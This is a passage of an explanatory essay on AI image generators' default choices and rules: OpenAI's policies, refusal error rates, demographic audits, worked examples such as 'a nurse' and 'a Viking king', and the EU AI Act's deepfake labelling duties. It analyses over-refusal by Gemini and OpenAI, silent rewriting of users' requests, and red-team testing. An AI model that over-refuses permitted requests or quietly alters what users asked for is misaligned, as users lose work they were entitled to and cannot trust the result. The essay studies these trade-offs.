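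Jang's team tried to separate its own discomfort with "offensive" content from the content's potential for harm. The earlier model's refusals of requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier" had implied that those features were insulting. Gemini's over-caution may have been a similar mistake.

OpenAI had previously tried to block all images of public figures in its DALL·E generators. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for its new generator, removed that block for adults and offered an opt-out to public figures who did not want to appear. OpenAI hoped to allow satire, education and political speech, and Jang added that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. Users could also generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context. OpenAI kept strict rules on images of children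 and did not let users imitate the style of living artists.

An opt-out may suit a politician whose staff can fill in the form. It can't protect a group such as food stamp recipients, because nobody can opt out on behalf of all of them. The woman in the Atlanta clip isn't a real person, so there was nobody to opt out of that depiction.

Jang's reasons may be sincere and may also suit OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that competitors such as Elon Musk's xAI imposed fewer restrictions, which may have put pressure on OpenAI.

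OpenAI has published some evidence that stricter refusals also block more acceptable requests. It hired outside testers to try to break its rules, then turned their attempts into automated tests. One version of the system blocked prompts and finished pictures that broke the rules, and another also let the chat model refuse before the generator started. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the extra refusals cut rule-breaking results from 8.6% to 4.8%, but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%.

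Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests break the rules. If each rate applies to its own kind of request, and a share *q* of requests break the rules, then:

$$\frac{\text{extra wrongful refusals}}{\text{rule-breaking pictures prevented}} = \frac{0.122\,(1-q)}{0.038\,q}$$

At *q* = 50%, OpenAI wrongly refuses about three people for each bad picture it prevents, and at 10% it wrongly refuses about 29. These figures come from deliberately difficult requests. On requests resembling everyday use, the extra refusals changed both rates by only 0.3 percentage points.

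### How varied GPT-4o's people were

OpenAI also tested what GPT-4o drew when a request such as "a happy person" or "a doctor" did not specify sex or race. It ran each request 20 times and sorted the people pictured into categories.

| Requests for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing men | 86% | 79% |
| Requests that produced both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Gender balance score (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
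| Pictures showing White people | 90% | 67% |
| Requests that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o was more varied on every measure, but for 54% of the requests, all 20 pictures showed the same sex. The balance score shows the same thing. It is Shannon entropy, which for a share *p* of men is:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score is 0 if every picture shows the same sex and 1 if the sexes are equal. A set of pictures with 79% men would score 0.74, so OpenAI evidently scored each request separately and averaged the results to get 0.27. This average is more useful than the overall share of men, because a generator that always drew doctors as men and nurses as women could show equal numbers overall, yet a viewer who saw only its doctors would see only men.

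OpenAI also measured the opposite error, using requests that it thought should allow no variety, such as "the founding fathers". DALL·E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. A company that doesn't test for both variety and historical accuracy can miss mistakes like Gemini's or fail to notice that its model draws every doctor as a man.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests don't identify the right mix of people. It wants images to show a "relevant range of possibilities" instead of only the most common kind of person. It says its choices may not match the population of any particular region, and it hopes to eventually adapt them to the user's location. OpenAI counted what the generator drew but didn't measure what viewers came to believe.

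### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". No clause covers demeaning pictures of a group as such. The closest clause forbids only "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". The ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" would cover a fake news report with a real station's name on the microphone, but probably not an invented woman shouting in a coffee shop.

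OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups in the February 2025 version. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent" and "harm minimization", according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rule on hateful content probably survives in some form. Welfare recipients aren't usually counted as a protected group, so the rule doesn't cover a picture that insults them unless it also insults them by race.

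Users may not use anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule is based on the assumption that the harm comes from viewers mistaking a fake for the real thing. But the deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma lowered viewers' opinions of both politicians even though viewers found the clips much less believable than genuine speeches. An obviously fake picture of a politician doing something disgusting could therefore comply with the rule and still hurt the politician's reputation.

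OpenAI has acted against pictures of real people for reasons other than deception. *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after users made clips that his estate and OpenAI called "disrespectful". Viewers who knew that King died in 1968 could tell that the clips were synthetic, so the main objection can't have been that the clips fooled people.

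The rules allow photorealistic pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) warns that greater realism could produce "more convincing deepfakes", including sensitive pictures of "real people, places or events". OpenAI says such pictures violate its policies. A photorealistic picture of an invented crowd in an unnamed supermarket shows no real people, places or events.

OpenAI tested the new generator with prompts designed to make it break the rules. On the hate prompts, the main model drew an acceptable picture 87.7% of the time, the filters blocked 11.9%, and 0.36% were forbidden pictures that got through. These figures measure how well OpenAI enforces its own policies, so a stereotyped scene that the policies permit would count as acceptable. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 image system cards gives a rate of wrongful refusals, or repeats the 2025 measurements of race and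 sex.

The best clue to the current defaults is therefore informal. In *Create a group*, the blogger elmerdata found that ChatGPT Images 2.0 tended to draw groups as half men and half women whatever the real proportions. A few prompts from one person are weak evidence, but GPT-4o's groups were already close to even in 2025, at 56% men and 44% women.

OpenAI records a picture's origin in C2PA metadata and has added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These help platforms and investigators, but someone looking at the picture can't see them. OpenAI also put visible marks on Sora videos, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), but closed Sora in April 2026.

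### Six choices for a default

A company can make six main choices about a request, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the table, "experiments" means studies of people who saw or chose pictures.

| Choice | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Draw instead of imitating a photograph when the user names no style | Photorealistic streets raised support slightly more than cartoons; realistic floods provoked more fear but no more willingness to act | Experiments on plans and disasters; judgement for portraits of groups |
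| Vary the people | Viewers' estimates of who does a job moved towards the portraits they saw | Experiments for the effect; judgement for the right mix |
| Offer several pictures | People picked more stereotyped images when more of the options were stereotyped | Experiments for the effect; judgement for the number |
| Add a visible mark | AI labels modestly lowered belief in false posts, and many people missed them | Experiments on events; judgement for beliefs about groups |
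| Ask the user a question | None | Judgement |
| Refuse | OpenAI's error rates | Tests of the generator; judgement for the effect on viewers |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, models should ask for clarification when they need it or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI warns there against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which fairly describes adding variety to a historical scene without telling the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Short requests for pictures are often difficult because they give the model almost no instructions to follow.

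### "A nurse"

An image generator asked for a picture of a nurse has to choose the nurse's sex and race, because refusing would be absurd and asking the user to specify them would be tiresome.

Suppose seven in eight nurses in the user's country are women. Stable Diffusion XL, which drew 99% of its nurses as women, would make male nurses seem far too rare. Showing equal numbers of men and women would make male nurses seem four times as common as they are. If a generator draws each nurse at the real rate and offers four pictures, about 59% of sets will include no men (0.875⁴). Always including one man in a set of four would double the real share, and one man in a set of eight would match it.

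Experiments give a reason to care about the proportion, but matching the employment figures is a judgement. Matching them seems the better choice when a request gives no context, because a picture of a nurse will often illustrate something about nurses in general. A recruitment campaign that wants more men to apply has a good reason to ask for something else, and can specify it briefly in the prompt.

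The user will probably publish only one of the eight pictures. Someone who picks the picture that looks most like a nurse will pick a woman, and the audience will never see the man. The experiments on choosing pictures suggest that a varied set still helps, but they don't show that the published pictures would match the real share.

Race is harder, since eight pictures can't show every group at its true proportion. Choosing each nurse's race at random from the local proportions would give an accurate mix over thousands of requests, but some users would get nurses all of one race and think the generator biased. The generator would also have to adapt to the user's location, which OpenAI hopes it will do.

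The other choices do less to correct the skew. Changing the style doesn't remove it, because a drawn nurse still has a sex and usually a skin colour. A visible mark probably wouldn't correct it either, since the portraits of financial managers shifted people's choices even though viewers had learned that AI made them.

### "A Viking king"

In 2024, Gemini failed on requests that named a time and place but didn't mention race. Under the standard given by Google's Prabhakar Raghavan, the picture should fit the time and place requested. OpenAI's test of historical requests would presumably count a change of race as an error.

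That test is strongest for the founding fathers, since the request refers to particular men whose portraits survive. "A Viking king" describes a type of person, so OpenAI's assumption that the request has one correct appearance is a historical judgement, and historians might disagree about borderline cases. The assumption also covers only some features of the picture. Four kings can reasonably differ in age, build, hair and clothes, so offering several pictures is useful even when variety in race is not.

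If a user requests "a Black Viking king" for a play or a game, both companies' stated rules favour drawing it. OpenAI expects its model to follow such requests "even if that means being historically inaccurate". Refusing would repeat Gemini's other fault of rejecting too many requests and would block many novelists and game designers, though drawing the image lets the occasional user post it as history.

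The most misleading pictures may be ones that show the king's race correctly but get other details wrong. Vikings didn't wear horned helmets into battle, but popular pictures often show them doing so, and a generator trained on those pictures may repeat the mistake. It could pass a test of race on every picture while putting every king in a horned helmet. Photorealism might make such a mistake more convincing, but nobody seems to have tested this. The trivia experiments do suggest that a related picture makes a claim feel a little truer, so the picture would probably make a caption about horned helmets slightly more believable.

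Viewers won't mistake a picture of a Viking for a real photograph, because nobody could have taken one. An origin label would tell them what they already know, but a note such as "costume not historically accurate" could correct a false belief. Asking the user "history or fantasy?" makes more sense here than asking a question does for the nurse, because the answer affects nearly everything in the picture. The generator could also skip the question and offer one historical version and one fantasy version. These points are all judgements.

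### "Welfare recipients looting a shop, realistic photo"

The user has specified the style but not the looters' race, so the generator would have to choose it. In the portrait audit, most of the faces Stable Diffusion XL drew for "poor" looked Black. A generator with the same skew would turn an insult to welfare recipients into a racial stereotype that the user may not have asked for. Matching the looters to the real racial makeup of welfare recipients would remove that stereotype, but the picture would still show recipients as thieves.

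It is unclear whether OpenAI's published rules allow the request. The picture doesn't harass an identifiable person, and looting isn't obviously hate-based violence. Posting the picture as news would be deceptive, but the generator has no way to detect in advance whether the user will do that. A clear ban on such scenes would also block legitimate uses by history teachers, film-makers, and a newspaper illustrating a story about the 2025 clips.

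Refusal would also block too little. A user could request "shoppers looting a supermarket, realistic photo", which is an ordinary crime scene, and then write "welfare recipients" in the caption. No filter on the prompt or the picture could catch the claim, because neither would contain it. This is probably the strongest reason not to rely on refusal.

A generator can also change the request. OpenAI trained one version of its previous generator, called thinking mode, to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that thinking mode drew a forbidden picture in 6.7% of tests, compared with 22.0% for the standard version. After the filters, the rates were about 0.8% and 0.9%, so the safer drawing made almost no difference to the final result. For the looting request, the safe picture might show people queuing outside a closed benefits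 office. If the generator made that change without telling the user, it would repeat the problem that annoyed Gemini's users, who asked for one thing and got another.

Unlike the Atlanta clip, a drawing wouldn't mislead people by passing for news footage. It is unknown whether a drawing would do less harm to viewers' opinions of welfare recipients. The students in the 1980 experiment thought less of recipients after reading a magazine portrait of one, so the harm doesn't depend on a convincing photograph. A visible mark wouldn't tell viewers how rarely recipients steal, and users can crop it out unless it runs across the middle of the picture.

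If a company asked users what an image was for, a teacher could get past a refusal by explaining. The question would stop few people who want to mislead, since they can lie, but a false answer might make it easier for the company to suspend their accounts later.

On balance, the generator should decline to make an unmarked photorealistic version, tell the user so, and offer a drawing of the same subject or a photorealistic picture with a large mark across it. It should also refuse to add a real shop's or broadcaster's logo, because that makes a false claim about a real organisation. This recommendation rests almost entirely on judgement. The experiments support only the assumption that such a picture could affect viewers who know it is invented, and they support it better for events and occupations than for welfare recipients.

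People who dislike Google's or OpenAI's answer to a prompt can also use another generator. In 2025, The Decoder described xAI's restrictions as looser, and people can run Stable Diffusion XL on their own computers, where no company's filter checks the prompt or the finished picture. Researchers retrained that model to make its portraits more varied, and anyone with similar skills could retrain it to make them more stereotyped. Stricter rules at Google and OpenAI would still make these pictures harder to get for people who won't go to that trouble, but nobody has measured how many would give up and how many would switch.

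## The European Union's labelling rule for synthetic images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies more widely than a company's own rules, which bind only the people who use its generator. It covers every company that offers an image generator in the EU, including free and open-source generators, and people who publish certain synthetic pictures there as part of their work. It regulates only whether people can find out that AI made the pictures, not what they show.

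### Two duties and a lighter one

Article 50 divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses such a system professionally, as a newspaper, a city council or a paid influencer might.

The provider has to mark every picture in a form that software can read, and make sure people can check for the mark. Viewers don't see it unless they run the picture through a detection tool. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) write in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's voluntary guide to compliance, that no single technique is yet good enough for pictures that spread online. Companies that sign the code therefore use two: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. OpenAI already uses both.

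Providers do not have to mark minor edits such as cropping, sharpening or removing red-eye, but they must mark a picture if AI changes someone's body shape or skin colour, or adds or removes people in a way that changes its meaning.

The deployer's duty covers only pictures that count as deep fakes. Anyone who publishes one professionally has to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it, unless the law authorises its use in fighting crime. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people have to be able to notice the disclosure without a tool or a click.

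The duty is lighter for a deep fake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer still has to disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The disclosure could appear on a cinema ticket or in an exhibition leaflet.

The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. A picture that puts a politician in an obviously mocking scene qualifies, but a realistic AI video of the Holocaust on social media does not. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling duty applies.

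### What applies now

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers gave older generators four more months to comply with the marking duty. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Deployers label deep fakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark the output of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
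| Providers mark the output of systems launched earlier | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers label deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 | No duty, though the Commission encourages it |

National authorities do most of the enforcement. They can fine a company up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Does an invented person "exist"?

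The Act defines a deep fake as "AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons ...". This definition is broader than the usual meaning of deepfake because it can include a picture of an empty street, but also narrower because it excludes forgeries made by hand in Photoshop.

The European Commission counts a photorealistic woman who has never lived as an existing person, though she is not one in ordinary English. In its view, a picture meets the first condition if its subject could plausibly exist or have existed, and its list of "persons" includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas". The Commission reasons that pictures of invented people can deceive viewers as badly as pictures of real ones.

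The wording partly supports this reading, since "resembles existing persons" can mean that a picture looks like the sort of people who exist, rather than like one particular person. But the Commission tells deployers to judge resemblance by comparing the picture with its subject's distinctive features, and an invented woman has no real counterpart for that comparison.

Under the Commission's reading, the word "existing" also excludes little that the condition about false appearance doesn't already exclude. One of the Commission's examples of a picture that fails the "existing" test is a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which nobody would mistake for a photograph. A company facing a fine over a picture of an invented person could reasonably argue that lawmakers meant "existing" to exclude more than fantasy.

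The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. On a narrower reading of the rule, a clip of an invented shopper shouting in an invented supermarket would need no label. The Atlanta food-stamp clip might still need one, because its reporter held a microphone with a real station's logo, which arguably resembles an existing object.

### The label itself

Deployers who follow the code use a small icon built around the capital letters "AI". The EU supplies free versions reading "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED", and a plain "AI" icon that publishers can attach more information to. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage deployers to say what AI changed, such as a face, but signatories don't have to.

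The icon has to be visible at first exposure, without a click or sustained attention, and for long enough that people notice it. The code suggests the top right corner, away from anything that might cover it. In a video, the icon has to appear at the beginning, again after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Signatories place the icon in the picture itself or use an overlay that appears to be part of it.

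The EU tested several icon designs on people in several member states. People noticed all of them, but found those with a word such as "modified" clearer. The code's summary of these tests covers how people perceived the icons, but not whether the icons changed anyone's beliefs about an event or a group.

Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". It identifies the image's origin, so a viewer who takes it as a judgment on whether the caption is true has misread it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that many people misread labels this way. "People become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments," Höltervennhoff says in a press release by Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*.

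Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign have to show the authorities that their own method is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission.

### Four pictures

A news site that uses AI to add protesters and riot police to a real photograph of the Olympic torch relay has to label the picture, because it adds an invented protest to a real event and readers expect news photographs to be authentic. Article 50 doesn't apply if a graphic artist adds the same protesters by hand, as one did for Nash's experiments. The largest platforms might still mark the forgery, whatever software was used to make it, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking among the ways they can reduce serious risks.

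Small AI edits to a photograph don't make it a deep fake, and the European Commission gives the example of removing a passer-by. But removing a protester could change what readers believe about the event shown, so the publisher has to judge which kind of edit it has made.

The invented welfare recipient is a deep fake under the Commission's reading, but whether she must be labelled depends largely on who posts her. A private person who makes deep fakes and shares them on social media has no duty to label them. Someone who regularly earns money from them does, and this probably includes a person whose account earns payments for views. The duty also applies to professionals outside the EU who post on the open internet, although a European authority would struggle to fine an anonymous TikTok account in another country. People who only repost the clip aren't deployers.

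A clip made to look like a news interview would probably not qualify for the lighter duty, because it isn't evidently fictional. The TikTok tag on the Atlanta clip might be enough, because the Commission accepts a platform's labelling tool if the result is clear. The clip's "#AI" hashtag would be easy to miss. In any case, its maker would not have to label it today, because it dates from October 2025.

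Whether a city council should label a synthetic picture of a car-free street depends on where people see it. The street is real and the change is plausible, but residents at a planning meeting know they are looking at a proposal, so the picture wouldn't falsely appear authentic to them. The Commission similarly exempts a television presenter who explains melting glaciers in front of an AI animation. If the council posts the picture alone on social media, some people could mistake it for a photograph of a finished street, so the council should label it.

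Flattering pictures are harder to classify. The Commission counts an advertisement as a deep fake if AI makes the product look better than it is. This is only weakly analogous to a council showing mature trees when it can afford only saplings, because there is no finished street to compare the picture with. Viewers would not learn from the icon that the trees will be saplings.

Even a harmless-looking synthetic stock portrait of a nurse may need a label, because the Commission's test of authenticity includes whether real human beings were involved. On a hospital's staff page, readers would assume that the nurse works there, so the hospital would have to label the image. In a general leaflet about flu vaccines, readers may expect a model, and the image does not mislead them about anything they care about. Under the Commission's broad wording, the image probably still needs a label, though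 a hospital could reasonably argue otherwise.

If the hospital buys the portrait from a stock agency, the agency is the deployer, because it decided to use AI. The Commission expects the agency to take reasonable steps to keep the label in place, for instance through its contract with the hospital. The same approach would apply to AI-generated fashion models and influencers, which national laws on retouched photographs may not cover. It would probably not apply to smoothing a real model's skin, because the Commission treats cosmetic adjustments as minor. Norway, by contrast, requires a label for removing a pimple.

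### How the icon compares with the warnings in experiments

Most experiments have tested stronger notices than the EU's icon. Clark and Lewandowsky had people read a notice before the video, and Spearing and colleagues used a warning that filled the screen. Someone scrolling past the EU's icon sees two words in a corner at the same time as the picture.

The nearest equivalents to the EU's label are the small labels in the social media experiments. Wittenberg and colleagues' "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in false posts by 0.14 standard deviations, and the line under Adena and colleagues' AI image was easy to miss or forget. Israel and Norway use labels that cover about 7% of an advertisement, whereas the EU's code sets no minimum size.

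The icon can also appear late or be lost. A clip cut from the middle of a long video may not include it, and a platform's own overlay disappears when someone downloads the picture and posts it on another platform. Koltermann writes that platforms have to label certain AI content from August 2026, but the European Commission does not treat a platform as a deployer when it only hosts other people's posts. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve labels, without requiring it under the AI Act.

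A rough calculation shows how much these gaps could matter. Suppose that 40% of the views of false synthetic pictures are of pictures from professional publishers, that 80% of those publishers' pictures carry the icon at first, and that the icon survives in 70% of the views. If the icon works as well as Wittenberg and colleagues' label when it is present, the average fall in belief across all views is:

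$$0.14 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.03$$

The three shares are invented, but they allow a useful comparison of the remedies. Wording that worked twice as well would raise the result to about 0.06. Extending the duty to private posters would raise it to about 0.08 if they complied equally well. Making the icon survive every repost would raise it to about 0.045.

### China and California

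Other governments make platforms or generator companies more responsible for labelling. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require generator companies to add both a visible label and hidden metadata. People who post synthetic content have to declare it, and platforms have to check posts for it. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no metadata but the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if it has neither but detects signs of AI. The national standard published with the measures requires the height of the label's lettering to be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side.

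China's labels distinguish confirmed synthetic images from suspected ones. This suits viewers who have reason to doubt labels, since a platform's suspicion should influence them less than a confirmed label. The system also covers private posters, whom the EU exempts, but it requires platforms to inspect everyone's posts. However, a user who accepts responsibility for labelling can ask the generator company for an image without a visible label.

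California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Companies have to embed hidden data about a picture's origin, provide a free detection tool and give users the option of adding a visible label. The EU's code only encourages generator companies to offer a visible label, but EU law requires professional users to disclose their deep fakes. Starting in January 2027, the 2025 amendment requires large platforms in California to show users the origin data they find.

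### Labels or removal

Clark and Lewandowsky argue that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes instead of relying on transparency, because many participants who had been warned still judged John Carter by his faked video confession. Keeping people from seeing a deepfake prevents this influence.

The argument is sound but limited, because it compares a label with a perfect ban. Moderators would miss some deepfakes and remove some genuine or satirical videos. Labels also have some effect, since the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's effect. The EU's icon is much weaker than that warning, so these points support strengthening the icon more than they support keeping it as it is.

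Labels restrict speech less than removal does, because the publisher can still publish the image. But in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, labels made people doubt true claims that came with AI images, so a charity that uses a synthetic child to protect a real one may find that donors also doubt the hunger it describes.

The Commission also wants labels for reasons that have little to do with persuasion, citing personal autonomy, trust in the media and people's ability to verify where content came from. A viewer can reasonably want to know that a politician never spoke the words in a clip, even if the clip has already changed how she feels about him. Experiments on belief don't test whether Article 50 achieves these aims.

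The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, where labelling the images would do almost nothing for the victim. A woman in a fake nude picture is harmed whether or not viewers know it is fake. Lawmakers accepted that the ban restricts expression and justified it partly by its narrow scope, which for intimate images includes only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

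Clark and Lewandowsky argue for removing a fake confession on similar grounds, since the damage to reputation also outlasts disclosure. A realistic video of a real politician taking a bribe shows an identifiable person without their consent. But politicians are also the main targets of satire, and a mistaken removal during an election could do more damage than a labelled fake. The Commission stresses that labelling a deep fake does not make unlawful content lawful, so a politician could still sue for defamation.

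Removal is easiest to defend when a realistic fake shows a real, identifiable person confessing to or committing a serious wrong and is not evident satire. It is much less suitable for the invented welfare recipient, because she can't be defamed and a moderator would have to decide how fiction may portray a group.

### A better notice

The icon discloses that AI was involved. In most of the four cases, viewers need to know something else.

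| Picture | EU icon | More useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| Torch relay with added protesters | AI + MODIFIED | "AI added the protesters and riot police. The real relay passed with little disruption." |
| Invented welfare recipient | AI + GENERATED | "This woman does not exist. Investigators confirm fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 recipient households." |
| Proposed car-free street | AI + MODIFIED, if the picture could pass for a photograph | "Proposal. The budget covers saplings, not mature trees. The street would lose 12 parking spaces." |
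| Portrait of a nurse | AI + GENERATED, in most uses | "Illustration. Not a member of our staff." |

Each of these notices begins by identifying what is invented or not yet real. The publisher knows this, so lawmakers could require its disclosure without hiring fact-checkers. Such a notice would also have ruled out the possible misreading of "Photoshopped" in Nash's first experiment.

Facts about the wider world, which the nurse's notice doesn't need, are harder to require. Someone who invents a welfare cheat to provoke anger is unlikely to add the real fraud rate, so a fact-checker, a platform or other users have to supply it.

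A longer notice may also go unread. Researchers could test this by showing people a mock social media feed with one of five versions of the same post:

- the caption alone;
- the caption and picture;
- the caption, picture and EU icon at its usual size;
- the same, with a line on what AI changed;
- the same again, with the relevant fact.

Participants would then say whether the event happened, how common such events are and whether AI made the picture. Comparing their answers with those of the group that saw only the caption would show how much the picture added. Some posts should pair AI pictures with true claims, and others should pair genuine photographs with false ones, to show whether belief in true claims falls or belief in false ones rises.

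A week later, the researchers would show half the participants the picture again without its notice, as if someone had reposted it, and question everyone a second time. If the fuller notice works better than the icon on the first day but loses its advantage after the repost, the EU should put more effort into keeping labels attached to images than into rewording them. The EU's AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so the results could inform the next version.
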